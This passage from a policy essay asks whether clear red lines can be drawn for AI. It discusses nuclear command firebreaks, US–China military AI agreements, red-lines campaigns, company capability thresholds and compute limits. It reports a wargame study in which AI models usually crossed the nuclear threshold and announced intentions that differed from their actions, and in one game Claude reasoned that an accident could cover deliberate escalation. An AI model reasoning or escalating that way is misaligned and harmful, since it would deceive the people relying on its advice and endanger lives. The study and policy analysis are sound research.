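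The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are working on more specific rules. According to the European Leadership Network's project page, *Firebreaks*, the three groups will draw up a list of policy options and test them in tabletop exercises, first for the United States and then with experts on other nuclear powers. The Carnegie Corporation of New York is paying for the work.

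In his speech, Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states build automated "firebreaks" into their command systems to block any step towards nuclear use that no human has approved. AI used for early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority, and governments would not use AI to choose nuclear targets. The rule about targets would restrict AI before the final decision, by keeping it from producing some of the options presented to the president.

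These are safety devices inside one country's own systems, and they would work even if a rival knew nothing about them, whereas the firebreak that Enthoven and Kahn described was visible to both sides. They could prevent an accident, but they would reassure a rival only if it could check that they were in place.

### The Trump–Xi meetings of autumn 2026

President Trump and President Xi met twice that autumn. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that at their September summit in Washington, Xi called for keeping AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel could matter for thresholds because, as in Kahn's "barely nuclear war", a government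 whose AI system had done something alarming would need to convince the other side quickly that it was a mistake.

Trump and Xi made a broader promise at their November meeting in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agreement as covering major military strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

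The new promise covers far more than the 2024 statement but draws a weaker line. Like Schelling's "some nuclears", it leaves the amount undefined. "Involved" does not specify how much involvement is required, so a soldier who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute is involved in the decision. A limit to "major" strikes does not specify how large a strike must be.

### AI models on a Kahn-style ladder

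If AI systems are going to help write the list of options, it matters which options they would include. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, 18 against each other and three against copies of themselves.

Payne, of King's College London, adapted Kahn's 44 rungs into 30 options, scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450. The models received verbal descriptions of the options but not the scores, so they had to infer which were more severe. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Occasionally the program replaced the chosen action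 with a more severe one, and it told only the model whose action it had replaced that this was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
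|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the program made an already extreme choice worse. On one of those turns, the model had described its planned strikes as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

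Payne found that all three models treated the first use of nuclear weapons as different in kind from anything below it, but usually crossed that threshold anyway. Gemini wrote after one crossing that "this changes the strategic calculus but does not end it". The models mostly stopped short of all-out war, a much higher threshold than the nuclear firebreak that has held since 1945. In Enthoven's terms, the nuclear line was recognizable, but the desire to stop at it was mostly missing. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrains people, or may have learned from Cold War writing that treats small nuclear weapons as usable.

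After a model used tactical nuclear weapons or went further, its opponent de-escalated only 18 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Accidents did not lead to restraint either. In one game, Claude reasoned that an accident its opponent believed was deliberate could provide cover for a real escalation.

Models look much more cautious in a second study. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put many versions of 76 crisis scenarios to eight models, five times each. The models had five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. These categories come from a standard dataset on disputes between states, not from Kahn, though they keep his line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its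 answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

Some of the gap comes from what the studies count. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or some 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, a little under half of such games would include nuclear use, still far short of 95 per cent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the games themselves, in which a crisis builds over many turns, a model can win or lose, and some scenarios set a deadline. The two studies also used different versions of Claude and Gemini.

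Neither study shows what a government would do with an AI adviser, or what human leaders would have done in the same scenarios. The human players in the early Cold War crisis games were more cautious, but those games were different. Payne's states are fictional, so no real lives are at stake. Jensen and colleagues left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When they reran some prompts with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers.

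The benchmark gives one reason to worry about AI-written menus regardless of how realistic its scenarios are. For 24 per cent of the escalation prompts, on average, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who saw only one answer could not tell that another run might have produced a different one.

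## Can a clear line be drawn through AI capabilities that grow by degrees?

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, a group of scientists, former politicians and campaigners asked governments to agree on limits that nobody may cross with AI. Their *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) calls for an international agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign.

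The text they signed contains no specific red lines. The organisers give examples on the campaign's website, but they don't endorse any of them and expect scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions. Some of the examples concern what people do with AI, such as handing it the decision to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance or passing it off as a human being. Others concern what AI systems can do, and would ban developing a system that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation, or one that its operators could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

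With less than four weeks to go, governments have not reached such an agreement. The closest they have come is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published on 21 September with the names of leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, verify them and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but they don't propose any thresholds. Neither the United States nor China signed. On 22 September, President Trump told the General Assembly that his government would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

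In November nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The developers promised to build ways to shut down their models, even during training, and all the signatories promised to work on a common framework for evaluating models. They set no shared limit on risk, and CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year" (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Even if governments meet that request, the framework may come most of a year after the campaign's deadline.

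### Does a red line need a visible crossing?

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that supports work on AI safety, objected to the Call in an online exchange with one of its organisers. He takes a red line to be a threshold that people can recognise when someone crosses it and that triggers drastic action. He thought almost none of the Call's examples qualified. People already use AI for mass surveillance and pass it off as human. Models keep getting better at tests of self-replication, with no obvious place to stop. Some models arguably already help people towards weapons of mass destruction, so he could not see what a line there would mean.

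Habryka then made up three red lines, which would prohibit AI systems that threaten the jobs of a substantial part of the population, that communicate anything inaccurate, or that take water from communities short of it. He considered all three terrible policies, but he could not find a difference in form between them and the campaign's examples. He worried that the signatories had agreed to very different things and would find this out only when somebody had to write the rules.

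Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the executive director of CeSIA, conceded that limits on capabilities have a grey area, but he saw this as a reason to draw a line, since without one people might slide gradually into building superintelligence. In aviation and nuclear power, he said, the red line is a number, such as one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe per year. That number could have been ten times higher or lower, and he didn't care which, so long as there was a threshold. A treaty could state the principle and leave a technical body to set and update the figures.

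Other industries have numerical limits of this kind. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core, and aviation regulators allow about one in a billion per flight hour for a failure that would destroy an aircraft. Engineers can estimate such figures from decades of records on how often pumps, valves and engines fail, but nobody has comparable records of AI systems escaping human control.

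Those industries also have regulators, who can inspect a design, refuse a licence or ground a fleet, so an airline doesn't need to guess whether its competitors are keeping to the limit. Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned public trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Schelling's limits, by contrast, had to hold between enemies with no regulator over them.

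Rivals do sometimes agree on an arbitrary number. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted a ceiling of 3.67 per cent on uranium enrichment, and international inspectors confirmed that it was complying. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran went to 4.5 per cent the following year, and to 20 and then 60 per cent in 2021. Segerie is right that governments can create a line where there was none, but this one held only as long as the bargain behind it, after which 3.67 per cent was no more natural a stopping place than 4.

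The campaign's organisers want an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. If the United States and China accepted one, most of Habryka's objection would become a question of how to word the line. Neither has, so his objection still holds for any line meant to bind both countries. Segerie's reply is much stronger within a single jurisdiction that has a regulator, such as the European Union.

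### If-then commitments

AI companies have been drawing their own lines. Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the method in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if those protections are not ready. People can agree on what to do about such a model even if they disagree about when, or whether, it will arrive.

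Karnofsky called the dangerous capability itself a tripwire. Nobody can observe a capability directly, so in practice a test result has to trigger the response, and a sensible developer picks a result that a model should reach before it has the dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, defines "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds below them. If the critical level were the ability to give real help in making a pathogen, the alert might go off when a model first beat most biologists at fixing failed experiments.

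OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally linked capability thresholds to safety levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels.

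A grey area matters less if the developer has to prove that its model is on the safe side of it. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which Chinese and Western scientists produced through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, recommends this and suggests that developers could use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for help with weapons. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, also as a precaution.

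### Thresholds reached, thresholds rewritten

OpenAI has since declared that a model reached a much higher threshold. On 18 August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, reported that OpenAI said it was slowing the development and release of new models. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards for the release, and later versions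 of Astra are now public.

So the threshold affected what the company did. The new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power required, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But OpenAI was rewriting the framework while it was deciding whether Astra had crossed one of the framework's thresholds. It may have had good reasons, since the people who wrote the threshold in 2025 had never seen a model like Astra, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the changes corrected the framework or weakened it. There is also a dispute about who judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still exists (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

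AI companies have revised their own lines. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that pausing would do little good while competitors continued.

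Anthropic's argument and OpenAI's clause about competitors have the same logic. Each company expects to hold its line only if the others hold theirs, and none can be sure the others will. The warring governments Schelling described had the same difficulty, but they could see each other's bombers, while AI companies can see less of what their competitors are doing.

### A fifth of the time

CeSIA and The Future Society now prioritize a single line, on recursive self-improvement. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with AI Safety Connect, asks governments to limit such self-improvement until it can be done safely. The groups object that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify. This line is close to MAIM's red line, and OpenAI's version of it is unusually precise.

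Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it can fully automate AI research. The early sign of this is an AI agent that works as a superhuman research scientist. The later sign is that the model causes a "generational" improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and that this pace lasts for several months. The rewriting that began in August 2026 may change this wording.

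To decide whether OpenAI had crossed this line, an auditor would first need to know how long a model generation took in 2024. The four-week figure is meant to be a fifth of that time, which implies 20 weeks. But OpenAI announced o3 only 14 weeks after it previewed o1, and released it 31 weeks after. A fifth of 14 weeks is less than three weeks, and a fifth of 31 is more than six, so the threshold changes by a factor of two depending on whether the auditor counts to o3's announcement or its release.

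Then the auditor would have to decide how much improvement counts as a generation. Suppose o3 scored 30 points higher than o1 on some test. If a later model scores 95 per cent, its successor cannot gain another 30 points, however much better it is. A harder test would solve that problem, but the auditor would have to run o1 and o3 on it too.

The auditor could use a measure that is less likely to hit a ceiling, such as pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining but before any further training. If OpenAI's internal records showed that this loss had been falling ten times faster than in 2024 for several months, progress that took twenty weeks in 2024 would be taking two.

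On their own, those numbers would put OpenAI past its line. But loss is an odd way to measure a model generation, because the step from o1 to o3 came largely from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining.

The hardest part is establishing what caused the improvement. OpenAI's definition requires the model to cause it, but loss could also fall faster because the company bought more chips or its human researchers had better ideas. To separate these causes, the auditor might give some research teams the latest AI agents and others none, then compare their progress on the same problems. But a company racing its competitors has little reason to slow some of its teams by withholding the agents. And once the agents do most of the work, a team without them is no longer a realistic comparison.

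Because the faster progress must be sustained for several months, the later sign also comes very late. At four weeks a generation, three months would include three generations, or more than a year of progress at the 2024 pace, before anyone could declare that the line had been crossed. The early sign is supposed to prevent this. Yet OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) lists an automated AI researcher among the things the company is trying to build, along with ways for people to stay part of the self-improvement loop. If that researcher turned out to be better than any human one, OpenAI would achieve its goal and meet its own condition for a halt at the same time.

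OpenAI's own advisers review the evidence, and its leaders decide. No auditor has this job, and outsiders could attempt the calculation only if the company chose to give them the data.

### Counting operations

Governments can avoid much of this by regulating what goes into a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in 29 days. A developer can calculate the total before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what a dangerous capability is.

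A round number is also something of a focal point. If several officials had to write down the same limit without consulting each other, 10²⁵ would be a much better guess than 1.7 × 10²⁵. But 10²⁶ would also be a good guess. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used that number, and so does a 2025 California law.

The larger problem is that a fixed computing threshold corresponds to different levels of ability over time. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. A model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ in 2025 and 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026. A developer could then build an equally capable model with a ninth of the computing that triggers the rule, without hiding anything. Meanwhile, as training budgets grow, many unremarkable models would cross the threshold.

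The Commission can change the number and can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. Both powers help to keep the rule focused on dangerous models, but using them requires the judgements about capability that the number was meant to avoid.

### Four kinds of line

The table applies the earlier checklist to four examples. The last is a hypothetical ban on training any new general-purpose model.

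| Property | Banned use: AI launching nuclear weapons | Measured capability: OpenAI's self-improvement threshold | Training compute: 10²⁵ operations | Banned activity: no new general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | No, since the software is secret | No, since the developer holds the data | Partly, since outsiders can estimate it from chips and power | Partly, since the same datacenters also run old models |
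| Backed by convention | Yes, in most nuclear-armed states | Weakly, in policies that companies revise | Yes, in EU law | No |
| Backed by emotion | Yes | Hardly | No | Among some campaigners |
| Comes before most of the harm | Yes | Doubtful for the later sign | Usually, but less so as efficiency improves | Yes |
| Easily defined | Yes, until someone asks what a human decision is | No | Yes | Yes, until someone asks what counts as new |
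| Without a rival | Mostly | No, since a quarter would do as well as a fifth | No, since 10²⁶ is as round | Yes |

The capability threshold does worst of the four, although it is the only one that directly measures what people are worried about. Compute is far easier to count, but it is only a proxy for danger and is becoming a less reliable one. Rules within one jurisdiction work better when they combine the two, so that a regulator uses compute to choose which models to examine and capability tests to decide what happens to them.

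A ban on an activity is the nearest equivalent of "no gas". Segerie offered a similar-sounding rule, a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. But a company approaches superintelligence through a series of ordinary models, so that ban still needs a capability threshold to determine which model goes too far. A ban on all new general-purpose models would not need a threshold, but it would stop useful models along with dangerous ones, a much greater sacrifice than the European armies made when they left their gas in storage. Someone would also have to decide whether a company that spends a month retraining an old model has made a new one.
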